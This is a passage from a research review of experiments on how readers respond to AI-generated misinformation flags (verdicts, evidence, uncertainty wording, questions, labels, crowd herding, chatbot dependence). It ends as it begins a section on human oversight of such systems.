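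A platform could instead tell readers how often its flags are wrong. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested this idea in a lie-detection task, where people had help from AI systems of varying quality. Overall, participants who knew how accurate the AI was gained from relying on it, while those who didn't know had no significant gain. Knowing the accuracy also helped people avoid losses from a poor system, because they relied on it less.

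Giving people some control over the system might also help. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which wrong predictions easily misled people who were checking claims, but did so far less often when people could change the inputs and watch the prediction update. That takes more effort than most people will put into checking a post, but it may suit a browser tool for readers who have already decided to investigate.

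A platform that discloses its detector's accuracy would also have to choose the right number. The detector in the earlier example was right about 89.5% of all posts, but only 30% of its flags were correct. A reader who saw "90% accurate" beside a flag would reasonably conclude that the post was almost certainly false, when it was more likely to be true. "About 3 in 10 posts with this flag turn out to be false" would be less misleading and give the reader a reason to look at the evidence.

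## How verdicts, evidence, uncertainty and questions change the reader's response

A wrong flag does most of its harm when readers adopt its conclusion. Platforms could avoid some of that harm by offering evaluative support, which means supplying evidence or considerations without recommending an answer. For example, a reader of the post about dog bites would get the city's figures and have to work out what follows from them.

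*Keep talking and nobody decides*, by Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues, compares the two approaches most directly. Its 99 participants, whose median age was 22, judged ten social media posts, four of which contained misinformation, and could discuss each post with a chatbot. For five posts, the chatbot's first message gave a recommendation, such as that the post "probably" or "definitely" contained misinformation, or that it didn't. For the other five, the first message mentioned "many different opinions and pieces of information" about the post but gave no recommendation. Both kinds of message ended with an offer of help.

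| | With a recommendation | With evaluative support |
|---|---|---|
| Posts judged correctly | 82% | 76% |
| Messages sent per post | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 6) | 4.10 | 4.01 |

The differences in accuracy and in messages were small but statistically significant. Over five posts, participants with evaluative support averaged less than one extra message and about a third of an extra error. More engagement therefore came with more errors, the opposite of what supporters of attention cues would hope.

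However, the experiment could not show the harm that evaluative support is meant to prevent. Mortaga and colleagues report no wrong recommendations and leave less reliable systems to future research. If every recommendation was right, a participant who followed them all without reading the posts would have scored 100%, and independent thinking could not have improved on that score.

Correct recommendations raised accuracy by 6 percentage points compared with evaluative support. Wrong ones might lower it by the same amount, since right and wrong labels had about equal influence in Tafur and Sarkar's experiment. If so, recommendations would be better than evaluative support whenever more than half of them were right. That should easily be true of a chatbot that comments on every post. It would not be true of the detector in the earlier example, because only 30% of its flags were right. On flagged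 posts, its recommendations would lower accuracy by 2.4 points compared with evaluative support, to 73.6%.

The evaluative support in this experiment was also limited. The first message contained no evidence, so what participants learned depended on what they thought to ask GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Mentioning "many different opinions" may have made settled questions look open. Because nobody judged posts without a chatbot, we can't tell whether the evaluative version helped slightly or hindered participants.

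### Explanations that make a warning more convincing

Most experiments on explanations keep the verdict and add reasons for it. The reasons can give readers something to check or just make the verdict more persuasive. Both kinds raise readers' accuracy when the verdict is right, but only reasons that readers can check offer any protection when it is wrong.

*Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) provides an early example of a persuasive explanation. In its first experiment, with 552 people, some false headlines carried a warning that a machine learning algorithm disputed them. Neither the warning nor an added statement that the algorithm was 97% accurate made a detectable difference to how well people told false headlines from real ones.

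In the second experiment, with 624 people, one version of the warning included a chart with three bars, showing the reliability of the source and the truthfulness of the content and of the pictures. People who saw the chart recognised 78.3% of the false headlines, compared with 70.1% in the group without warnings. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.20 to 1.41, which was only just statistically significant.

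The researchers invented both the algorithm and the scores. A short bar for "content truthfulness" only repeats the verdict as a picture, so it gives the reader nothing to look up. The chart seems to have worked because it made people take the warnings more seriously, and every warning in the experiment was on a false headline. It did not teach them to spot false news, since their advantage had disappeared when they judged new headlines without warnings a few minutes later.

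Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of explaining how a labelling system worked in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* They asked 1,473 Americans to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines. Plain labels on the false headlines widened the gap in likelihood of sharing between true and false headlines by 0.14 points. Labels that also described how the system combined software with ratings from ordinary people widened it by 0.22 points. The difference between the two kinds of label was not statistically significant.

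Every label carried the same description, so the description could not help anyone assess a particular headline. Epstein and colleagues also made every label correct by design. As they acknowledge, accepting a label in their experiment was therefore the same as correctly judging whether the headline was true, whereas people should normally trust a system only as much as its performance justifies.

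In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2023) had 80 people check claims using either a language model's explanations, some of which were wrong, or passages from a search system. People who read the explanations worked faster than those who read the passages and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong.

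A fluent explanation is dangerous when a model's verdict is wrong, because the same model writes the reasons, and they will usually support the mistake. Passages that someone else wrote for another purpose have at least some chance of contradicting the verdict.

### Highlighted words

Another kind of explanation shows which words in a post influenced the detector. Yao (2026) tested this kind in a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*. The detector was wrong about 10 of the 25 short news items used. Seventy participants judged each item, saw one of five displays, and then judged it again.

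In one display, participants reviewed the item without advice. The other four gave the detector's verdict and a score. One also highlighted words in colours that showed how strongly each had pushed the detector towards "true" or "fake". Another revealed the highlights three at a time as participants clicked. A third added a notice to these staged highlights: "This model may fail on satire, ambiguous framing, or unfamiliar events."

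| Display | Switched to the verdict when it was wrong | Ended up agreeing with a wrong verdict | Ended up agreeing with a correct verdict | Median time on the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 32.1% | 60.7% | 91.4% | 2.6 seconds |
| All highlights at once | 32.9% | 61.4% | 91.0% | 4.0 seconds |
| Highlights in stages | 22.1% | 58.6% | 94.3% | 7.8 seconds |
| Highlights in stages, with notice | 27.1% | 52.1% | 87.6% | 8.8 seconds |

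Showing all the highlights at once gave no protection against wrong verdicts. This isn't surprising, because highlights give information about the detector, not about whether the post is true. If "doubled" is highlighted in the post about dog bites, the reader learns that the detector associates the word with false news but still doesn't know how many people were bitten.

Participants switched to a wrong verdict less often when they saw the highlights in stages (31 times out of 140) than when they saw them all together (46 times). But in Yao's statistical model, this difference could have been due to chance. Participants also spent almost twice as long on the staged display. The extra time may be why they resisted more, in which case any delay might work equally well.

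People who saw the notice agreed less often with the detector's verdicts, whether those verdicts were wrong or correct. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the notice made people give the detector's verdicts less weight in general, without helping them recognise its mistakes.

When participants looked at an item again without advice, they changed 11 of 350 answers, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. They could not search, and they had just been thinking about the item, so readers of a feed might gain more from a second look. Still, a flag that only prompts readers to look again may achieve very little unless it leads them to new information.

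### Reasons that concern the claim

A flag can point to suspicious wording in a post or to evidence that contradicts the post. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of flag with one that gave no reason. They told some of their 291 American participants that software had checked the posts, and others that people had.

Participants understood the evidence-based checks better than those based on wording. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, they also preferred some explanation to none. Evidence-based checks made them more likely to think an algorithm lacks human judgement, which might be a healthy reaction if it led them to read the evidence. But these results concern trust and understanding, so they don't show whether people who understood a check better were also better at noticing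 when it was wrong.

Adding an explanation to a flag can raise readers' trust in it while making it slightly less effective. In *Does Explanation Matter?*, Barman and Colan (2023) showed 348 Americans COVID-19 headlines. Some of the false headlines were flagged as disputed by a fact-checker, and others had the same flag plus a short refutation copied from the fact-checker's website. People trusted the flag more when it included the refutation, but they rated those headlines as slightly more accurate than the ones with the flag alone.

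The difference in accuracy ratings only just reached statistical significance, and it may reflect differences between the headlines, since each participant saw different ones under the two kinds of flag. The result is weak evidence that refutations backfire, but it is a good reason not to judge whether a flag works by how much people trust it.

Reasons can also have a large effect without a separate verdict. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two kinds of explanation for claims about COVID-19. "Content" explanations discussed the claim's wording, such as an emotional tone, while "social" explanations discussed the speaker and the setting, including the speaker's record of accuracy. The 213 participants each judged eight claims.

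| Explanation | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 57.7% |
| Content only | 73.1% |
| Social only | 70.6% |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% |

Gong and colleagues left out the system's final verdict so that participants would assess the explanations for themselves. But each explanation gave a reason to think the claim was true or a reason to think it was false, and participants had to identify which in order to pass a screening test. When two explanations agreed, participants were therefore in effect still given a verdict, with two reasons for it.

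The spread of the scores suggests that people treated them that way. The standard deviation was only 5 points in the group whose explanations agreed, compared with 18 in the group without explanations. Each claim was worth 12.5 points, so nearly everyone in the first group must have got six or seven of the eight claims right. People who reasoned independently would probably have differed more. The averages combine explanations that pointed to the right answer with those that pointed to the wrong one, so they don't show how well people resisted a bad explanation.

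### Arguments on both sides

When the two explanations conflicted, one was always right and the other wrong. Participants did only slightly better than people who had no explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is discouraging for Miller's (2023) proposal in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. Miller argues that software should help people test their own hypotheses by supplying evidence for and against each one, instead of recommending answers. A reader who suspects that dog bites doubled could ask for evidence for and against this. The paper does not test whether the approach improves decisions.

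Si and colleagues similarly had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced people's over-reliance on wrong explanations, but they did not do significantly better than with search results. The reduction is a respectable result, but a platform would have to produce twice as much text for no clear advantage over showing search results.

The conflicting explanations in the COVID-19 experiment were also a poor test of Miller's proposal. Neither an emotional tone nor the speaker's record settles whether a claim is true, so participants had to weigh two weak clues. Some relied on what they already believed, while others examined the explanations more closely and wanted more evidence. Conflicting dog-bite statistics would at least give readers something substantial to compare, such as the years each set covered.

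### Wording that expresses doubt

A platform can keep the verdict but word it less firmly. Mortaga and colleagues used recommendations of three strengths, worded with "may", "probably" and "definitely". The paper gives only the overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people relied less on "may" than on "definitely".

Choosing an accurate word is hard because a true statement can still mislead. In the earlier example of graded flags, 80% of the strong flags were right, so "probably false" would suit them. Only 18% of the weak flags were right. "May be false" is true of those posts, but it is also true of almost any post in the feed. Readers who see it under only some posts will reasonably assume that the platform has a specific reason to suspect them, and may put the chance that they are false far above 18%.

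The effect of an uncertain answer also seems to depend on its wording, since ChatGPT's unsure answers and the label "Unverifiable" had opposite results. Giving a number doesn't reliably solve this problem, as the claim of 97% accuracy in Seo and colleagues' first experiment had no clear effect.

The flag "The figure has no source" avoids the difficulty because it expresses no doubt, but this only works for faults the software can identify reliably.

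### Whether people or software did the checking

The evidence doesn't show that telling readers that software produced a flag reliably makes them more careful with it. In Seo and colleagues' first experiment, in 2018, 40% of participants placed a lot or a great deal of trust in a warning from fact-checking organisations, compared with 25% for one from an algorithm. Eight years later, Liao and colleagues found that people trusted the two about equally.

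The average hides opposite views of AI that roughly cancel out. Penn State reports that participants thought AI was objective and good at spotting warning signs in a post's language, but thought people were better at piecing evidence together. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks AI is better at sifting evidence than people believe. Readers who share the participants' views may therefore trust the software too much when it flags a post's wording and too little when it has found good evidence.

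Readers' politics also affects how they respond to AI fact-checks. The University of Colorado's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two online experiments in the United States and Britain. Fact-checks attributed to AI generally reduced belief in false news more than those attributed to people, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the reputation of the news source. People who defer more to AI may also follow more of its mistakes, so a larger fall in belief in false news does not necessarily mean better discernment.

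### Neutral labels that readers take as verdicts

Readers treat the label "AI-generated" as a sign that something is false. The label ought to be neutral, since it describes how someone made an image or a text, not whether its claims are true. For example, a newspaper could illustrate an accurate report on dog bites with an AI-generated picture of a dog.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. In the first of their two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". The label without a verdict therefore had more than half the effect of either label with one.

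The researchers also asked how likely people were to look for more information. If the labels had worked as prompts to check, this likelihood should have risen. Across all the labels it fell slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.08 in the second. The label "AI-generated" on its own made no clear difference. These were stated intentions, not actual searches, but they suggest that readers can treat a label as the answer instead of becoming curious.

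Lower belief was always an improvement in those experiments because every image was misleading. In the headline experiment described earlier, the same label also slightly lowered the perceived accuracy of true headlines, which is not an improvement. Wittenberg and colleagues explain that people assumed AI had made up the whole story.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found the same problem with pictures. They surveyed 1,354 people about true and false claims, some illustrated with AI-generated images and others with human-made ones. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, but also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

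The last effect resembles the implied truth effect. Someone who spreads a false claim with a genuine photograph gains credibility from labels on other people's pictures, and most of the misleading images in the Community Notes data described earlier were genuine but miscaptioned. AI-generated images that have lost their label could also gain credibility this way. The label is easy to remove because some platforms identify AI images from data attached to the file, and a screenshot does not keep that data.

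Participants in the focus groups had expected the labels to help them avoid deception. They were partly right, but a label about how a picture was made is a poor substitute for information about the claim.

### Asking instead of telling

A flag can also be a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether short statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some participants got an explanation of what was wrong with the reasoning, and others got the same point as a question. People recognised flawed statements better with the questions than with the explanations or no help.

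This is the best evidence that prompting people to think can work better than telling them the answer, but it has two limits. First, the AI system was always right, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the question points to a fault that isn't there. Second, people could find the flaw by rereading the statement, but even a good question wouldn't help them work out from a post how many people dogs bit last year.

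Questions should therefore work well for posts whose fault is visible in the post or the page it links to. If a post says that dog bites doubled but links to a count of reports, a flag could carry the question "Does the source count bites, or reports of bites?" A reader who opens the link can answer that in a few seconds. To answer "Is this true?", the same reader would have to use a search engine.

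A question's wording can also imply a verdict. "Why does the source not count bites?" assumes that the source does not count them, whereas "Does the source count bites?" leaves the matter open. Even an open question may raise suspicion, because readers know that the platform did not ask it about every post.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A designer can also have readers commit to a judgement before they see the software's conclusion. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can accept advice. Other examples make people wait for the advice or ask for it. As Yao reports, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs reduced over-reliance, but people rated them less favourably.

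Readers who judge first can still be misled by a wrong verdict. All of Yao's participants gave their own answer before they saw the detector's verdict. When a wrong verdict contradicted that answer, the answer was necessarily right, yet Yao's figures imply that participants abandoned it in 160 of 386 cases, or 41%. They switched more often when a correct verdict contradicted their answer, in 109 of 183 cases, or 60%.

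They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad than the Dutch students in the experiment by Snijders and colleagues, who could hardly do so. The comparison can't show that judging first made the difference, because both groups did it. The items differed, and the wrong verdicts in Yao's study may have been easier to recognise.

Letting readers judge first has considerable drawbacks on social media, because the platform would have to hide the flag until they had answered a question about the post. Readers who scrolled past would never see the flag, and those who answered might soon resent the questions, especially if most of the flags turned out to be wrong. The method seems better suited to a browser tool that readers open because they want to check something.

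### One flag in four forms

Suppose that the city recorded 410 dog bites in one year and 430 two years later, so the post claiming that they doubled is false. A platform could flag it in any of these ways:

| Form | Text of the flag | Evidence for this form |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "False" | Good evidence that it changes beliefs, whether it is right or wrong |
| Evidence | "City records: 410 bites in 2023, 430 in 2025", with a link | People understand such reasons better, but few experiments have tested whether they catch mistakes |
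| Uncertainty | "This post may be false" | Inconsistent effects that depend on the wording |
| Question | "Does the source count bites, or reports of bites?" | One favourable experiment, on logic and with a system that was always right |

The evidence flag leads to the same conclusion as "False". Anyone who compares 410 with 430 will see that the number did not double, so the flag should persuade most readers who take in the figures. The two flags differ when the software has made a mistake, such as finding the records of another city with the same name. "False" would hide that mistake, while a link to the records would expose it to anyone who opened them. Adding the state or country to the flag would expose it even to readers who didn't.

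This advantage depends on readers noticing, and the experiments give little reason to expect that most will. None of the experiments compared all four forms on the same posts with some of the flags deliberately wrong. Until one does, the case for showing evidence rests partly on the argument that readers can't correct a mistake unless the flag gives them the means to find it.

If the platform has no reliable figures, a question or a note about the missing source is better, because neither makes a claim the software can't support. "This post may be false" seems the weakest of the four. It gives no reason for the doubt, so readers who want to check the post have nowhere to start, and the rest will probably remember only the word "false".

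## Effects on crowds and on readers' own skill

The experiments on wording tested one reader at a time. On a platform, thousands of people may see the same flag on the post about dog bites, and many will also read comments from people who had already seen the flag. If forty comments call the post false, a new reader may take them for forty independent opinions, although all forty commenters may have followed the flag.

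Flags could also change readers over time. Someone who sees flags every day might get better at spotting false posts, or might stop trying.

### One label and many readers

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the crowd problem by adapting a standard economic model of herd behaviour. Readers judge one after another whether a story is true, and it is equally likely to be true or false. Each reader has a private impression, which is right with probability q, and sees all the earlier judgements. Every reader also sees the same AI label, "real" or "fake", which is right with probability a.

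The readers in the model are perfectly rational and know how accurate each source is. A source that is right with probability p changes the odds by a factor of p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each source has a weight that readers can add to the others:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The AI label is therefore worth this many private impressions:

k* = L_a / L_q

Suppose that readers' impressions are right 60% of the time, which gives them a weight of 0.41. An AI that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, so k* is about 2.1. The AI labels the dog-bite post "fake", but the first reader's impression is that it is true. The net evidence for "fake" is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, which is positive, so the reader calls the post fake. The second reader knows that the first would have said "fake" whatever their impression was, and so learns nothing from that answer. The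 same is true for every later reader, so they all agree with the label without adding any evidence for it. This happens whenever k* is at least 1.

If the AI is right only 55% of the time, its weight is 0.20 and k* is about 0.5. A first reader who thinks the post is true now says so, because one impression outweighs the "fake" label. If the second reader has the same impression, the evidence against the label is strong enough that everyone afterwards says "true". If the first reader instead agrees with the label, everyone afterwards says "fake". Readers can therefore overturn a weak AI's label whether it is wrong or right.

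Lu and colleagues derive how often each happens. When k* is below 1, the crowd settles on the truth with probability q/(1 − q + q²) if the label is right and q²/(1 − q + q²) if it is wrong. With q = 0.6, this gives:

| Accuracy of the AI | k* | Crowd is right when the label is right | Crowd is right when the label is wrong | Crowd is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.5 | 79% | 47% | 65% |
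| 59% | 0.9 | 79% | 47% | 66% |
| 61% | 1.1 | 100% | 0% | 61% |
| 70% | 2.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 59% to 61% makes the crowd less accurate, because readers stop contributing what they know. The AI has to be right about 69% of the time before the crowd does better by following it than by treating it as one more piece of weak evidence.

Even below the threshold, only about two readers on average reveal their own impressions before the crowd settles, and everyone after them copies.

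### What a majority is worth

If ten readers call the post fake, someone who assumes they judged it independently would put the odds that it is fake at about 58 to 1, or 98%. If all ten followed an AI that is right 70% of the time, the correct figure is 70%. More readers following the AI would push the mistaken estimate closer to certainty, but the correct figure would still be 70%.

A platform should not treat agreement with a flag as confirmation that the flag was right. Lu and colleagues recommend showing where the apparent consensus came from. For example, a platform could keep separate counts of reactions from before and after the flag appeared. Agreement among people who rate AI-written notes calls for the same caution if they can see one another's ratings.

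Adding the flag later doesn't prevent herding. In simulations where the flag appeared after some readers had already judged the story, a strong AI still swayed everyone who came afterwards. But if more than half the readers had answered before the flag appeared, the overall majority still reflected the earlier herd. A newcomer would then see a total that disagreed with recent readers' answers, and neither would reflect much independent judgement.

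### How real readers weigh the label

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an experiment that Lu, Li and colleagues reported in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* in 2022. The experiment had 480 sequences of 11 people, each of whom judged a news story, saw earlier participants' judgements, and then gave a final answer. Participants saw no AI label in a third of the sequences, saw one before forming an impression in another third, and saw one afterwards in the rest.

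The AI was right 75% of the time, while participants' own impressions were right 51.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. At those rates, k* is about 18, so perfectly rational readers would always have followed the AI. But the first person in a sequence agreed with the label only about 65% of the time, and all eleven people agreed with it in only 4% of the sequences where the label came first and 12% of those where it came later.

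On average, people gave the label about half the weight of their own impression (0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.67). They gave it as much weight as 6.1 judgements by earlier participants if they saw it before forming an impression, and as much as 3.5 if they saw it afterwards. Asking readers to judge first may therefore reduce a label's influence, although it still has much more influence than any one earlier participant's judgement.

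Participants varied widely around the average. The researchers' statistical model put about 20% of them in a group that gave the label more weight than their own impression. Another 46%, which the paper incorrectly calls a majority, trusted their own impression much more than the label. The remaining 34% did not fit clearly into either group.

The self-reliant readers had little knowledge with which to protect the crowd from the AI's mistakes. The majority in a sequence was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, and 33% or 38% of the time when it was wrong, depending on when participants saw the label. Overall, the majority was right in about 62% of the sequences with a label and roughly 54% of those without one. Following the AI every time would have given 75%. Independent judgement helps a crowd only if people have information that the software lacks, as residents of the city might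 about its dog bites.

Real readers seldom know how accurate a detector is, so its effect depends on how accurate they believe it is. In a simulation with q = 0.7 and an AI that was right 55% of the time, the crowd was right about 77% of the time if readers treated the AI as weak evidence. If they believed the AI was more accurate than they were, the crowd's accuracy fell to 55%. When readers distrusted a strong AI, the crowd only lost some of the information it provided. A platform that exaggerates its detector's accuracy therefore risks more than one that understates it.

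### Varied labels and expert review

The researchers simulated two remedies in groups of 60 readers whose own impressions were right 70% of the time. In the version closest to the human data, 60% of readers gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much.

One remedy is to give each reader a separate AI prediction instead of the same one. This raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% when the AI was right 85% of the time, and from 77% to 88% when it was right 60% of the time.

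These gains depend on the separate predictions having independent errors. Real detectors are often trained on similar data and search the same web pages, so they are likely to fail on the same posts. A platform with 60 independent detectors would do better to show everyone the majority verdict. Even if each detector was right only 60% of the time, that verdict would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the crowd in the simulation. Showing different labels to different readers would also be hard to explain to the person who wrote the post.

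The other remedy calls in an expert when the crowd is slow to agree. The idea is that readers' impressions tend to contradict a wrong label, so disagreement lasts longer. This remedy worked well in simulated crowds that gave the AI little weight. But in the mixed crowd with the stronger AI, readers who trusted the AI too much often made the crowd agree immediately, so the expert was called in only 13% of cases. The crowd still settled on the wrong answer for 69% of the wrong labels.

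Slow agreement is also only weak evidence that a label is wrong. With q = 0.6 and an AI below the threshold, the crowd takes 2.8 steps on average to settle when the label is right and 3.1 when it is wrong. This method can't detect the most dangerous wrong labels, which are the ones everyone accepts immediately.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, every story is either true or false, and readers' impressions are independent. The human data make the second assumption doubtful. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% across the 40 stories, far more variation than chance would produce. Some stories apparently gave most readers the same impression, and about a third of the groups went against the AI whether it was right or wrong. If a photograph misleads everyone in the same way, a crowd can agree on a mistake even when no software is involved.

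The model's assumption of equal starting odds matters even more. In a feed where 5% of posts are false, the odds that a post is accurate start at 19 to 1. A "fake" label from an AI that is right 70% of the time lowers them to about 8 to 1, and a reader's own suspicion lowers them to about 5 to 1. Perfectly rational readers would therefore keep believing every post, flagged or not. But the experiments with wrong labels showed that real readers often believe flags they shouldn't. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why agreement can be misleading than for predicting how a particular crowd will behave.

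### Peers, experts and an AI that makes mistakes

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of other people more directly in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*. They ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk with 40 health headlines, half of them false. When people judged the headlines alone, their accuracy was mostly between 50% and 60%.

The researchers first collected chains of judgements in which each participant saw the answers of those before them. They then showed new participants three, five or seven of these answers, followed by one from an invented "expert" marked with a graduation cap. The expert agreed with the AI half the time. Some participants also saw the AI's prediction, as had the earlier participants in their chain.

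The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The effects on accuracy look smaller because the researchers calculated them from single judgements, which vary more than the average scores they used for discernment.

| Experiment | AI predictions | Effect on accuracy | Effect on discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: experts claimed their own expertise (201 people) | All right | +0.35 | +1.04 |
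| 2: experts described as verified (208 people) | All right | +0.38 | +1.15 |
| 3: experts claimed their own expertise (373 people) | 80% right | +0.10 | +0.37 |
| | The right ones only | +0.23 | +0.73 |
| | The wrong ones only | −0.41 | −0.76 |
| | 55% right | No benefit | No benefit |
| | The right ones only | +0.29 | +0.86 |
| | The wrong ones only | −0.46 | −1.09 |

An AI that was always right helped people considerably, even when the expert contradicted it. But wrong predictions did more harm than right ones did good. Based on these effects on accuracy, an AI would have to be right about 61% to 64% of the time to help at all. The break-even figure for Tafur and Sarkar's labels was 49%. The AI with 80% accuracy made only about eight mistakes on the 40 headlines, so its figures may depend on peculiarities of those eight headlines.

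Overall, neither of the imperfect AIs significantly changed how willing people were to share real or false news. But when the more accurate one labelled a real headline as false, people became less willing to share it.

The experts did little to correct the AI. In the third experiment, a right answer from the expert raised participants' odds of judging correctly by about 36% compared with a wrong answer. A right prediction from the AI raised those odds by about 82% compared with no prediction, and a wrong one lowered them by about 64%. Verified experts had more influence, though still less than the AI. But each expert gave only a one-word answer, and a doctor who explained why a headline was wrong might have been more persuasive.

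Some of the AI's influence was indirect, because it changed earlier participants' answers, which then affected later participants. Participants seem to have allowed for this to some extent, since a correct majority had 24% to 37% less influence when it agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues suggest that people realised the majority might have followed the AI, but they didn't ask participants about this. A second source may also matter less once the first has given the same answer.

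The 2025 paper suggests making accurate AI labels more persuasive by displaying how many people agree with them. The 2026 model is a good reason not to do this, because a count such as "9,000 readers agree" would look like strong independent support even though most of those readers might be repeating the label.

### A month of help from a chatbot

People who get the right answer with help may not learn to find it themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* tested this over four weeks. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain and analysed data from 67, after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

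Participants completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they judged four news items, each a headline with a picture, discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help. The fake items had AI-generated pictures and headlines. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search. Beforehand, the researchers had removed every item that the chatbot misclassified.

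| | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After talking to the chatbot, on the same items (average of three sessions) | +21.3 |
| Unaided, at the start of the session: week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (not significant) |
| Unaided, on new items after the chatbot: week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

Participants were clearly more accurate while they had the chatbot's help. Those who had first judged an item wrongly changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and those who had judged it correctly almost always kept theirs. The chatbot was right about every item, so trusting it could not make participants less accurate.

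The fall of 15.3 points, about 0.6 of an item out of the four that each person judged, is harder to interpret. People increasingly took fake items for real, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. They may have become less vigilant, but no comparison group did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items in week 4 could also explain the decline.

Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because participants were not coming straight from half an hour or so with the chatbot. It did not fall significantly, with a confidence interval running from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The data therefore leave little room for an improvement, but they don't establish lasting harm. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that participants seemed to recover somewhat between sessions and that tiredness may have contributed to the drop after using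 the chatbot. The results fit the narrower claim in the paper's title, that the dialogues build no lasting skill, better than the paper's warning that AI may degrade people's abilities in the long term.

Some participants said the chatbot had taught them to compare sources, but one wrote in week 4 that it had checked the stories for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process". The researchers sorted participants into five types, such as "Growing Skeptics" and "Dependency Developers", but quoted this person as an example of both, so the percentages for each type are weak evidence.

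Guiding questions may be a better way to teach. When the chatbot asked them, people tended to detect more fake items afterwards without help (a correlation of 0.29). This fits the earlier experiment, in which questions helped people recognise bad reasoning better than explanations did. Accuracy during the conversations was slightly lower when the chatbot asked such questions, but not significantly. But the researchers tested many conversational strategies against several measures, so a few such correlations would appear by chance.

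### What flags might do over time

A brief flag could be less harmful than these conversations, or less useful. The chatbot discussed every item at length and tried to persuade people who were wrong. A flag takes a second or two to read and appears on few posts, so readers still have to judge most of their feed themselves. They have less opportunity to become dependent on it, but also less to learn from, since the word "False" doesn't show them how anyone found the mistake.

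Flags could cause a different kind of dependence. Participants in the chatbot study knew when they no longer had help, but readers of a feed can't tell whether anyone has checked an unflagged post. Readers who rely on flags may stop examining unflagged posts, which would be a lasting version of the implied truth effect.

The other evidence on duration is indirect. The benefit of Seo and colleagues' chart warnings disappeared within minutes, and the scepticism that Hoes and colleagues measured faded within a week. Both experiments were brief, so neither shows what months of daily flags would do.

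Repeated exposure to software can also increase people's trust in it. Lu and colleagues (2025) mention an experiment in which AI models learned each person's way of judging credibility, and the models' influence grew over time. Such a tool may feel reliable because it usually agrees with its user, but that agreement is a poor reason to believe it when the user is wrong.

Changing what someone believes about one claim is easier than teaching a skill. Rani and colleagues cite work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI produced a large and lasting fall in belief in conspiracy theories by giving people facts that answered their own arguments. Someone who learns the city's dog-bite figures may remember them for months but still not know how to check a claim about burglaries.

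Teaching people to evaluate claims seems more promising. Rani and colleagues cite studies in which lessons on common fallacies made people better at detecting fake news, although they don't report how long the improvement lasted. They also mention that doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without the software. Doctors have far more training than most readers of a feed, so expertise alone may not prevent a skill from fading.

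None of the flag experiments described earlier measured people's unaided judgement after weeks of seeing flags. A useful trial would randomly assign people to a feed with verdict flags, evidence flags or no flags for several months. Researchers would then test everyone on new posts without flags, both immediately and some weeks later, using posts of equal difficulty each time. The group without flags would show how much judgement changes anyway, and the later test would distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary habit of waiting for a flag.

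## Meaningful human oversight when each decision matters little

Readers follow many wrong flags, and a crowd can repeat a wrong flag until it looks like common knowledge. Someone therefore has to be able to find and correct these mistakes. Laws and company policies call this human oversight and often add that it must be "meaningful" or "effective". In practice, that means overseers must have the information, time, power and motive to correct the system.

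Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that isn't connected to anything doesn't count.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to notice that something is wrong and which action would help.
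- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or hopelessly bored person may be unable to do.
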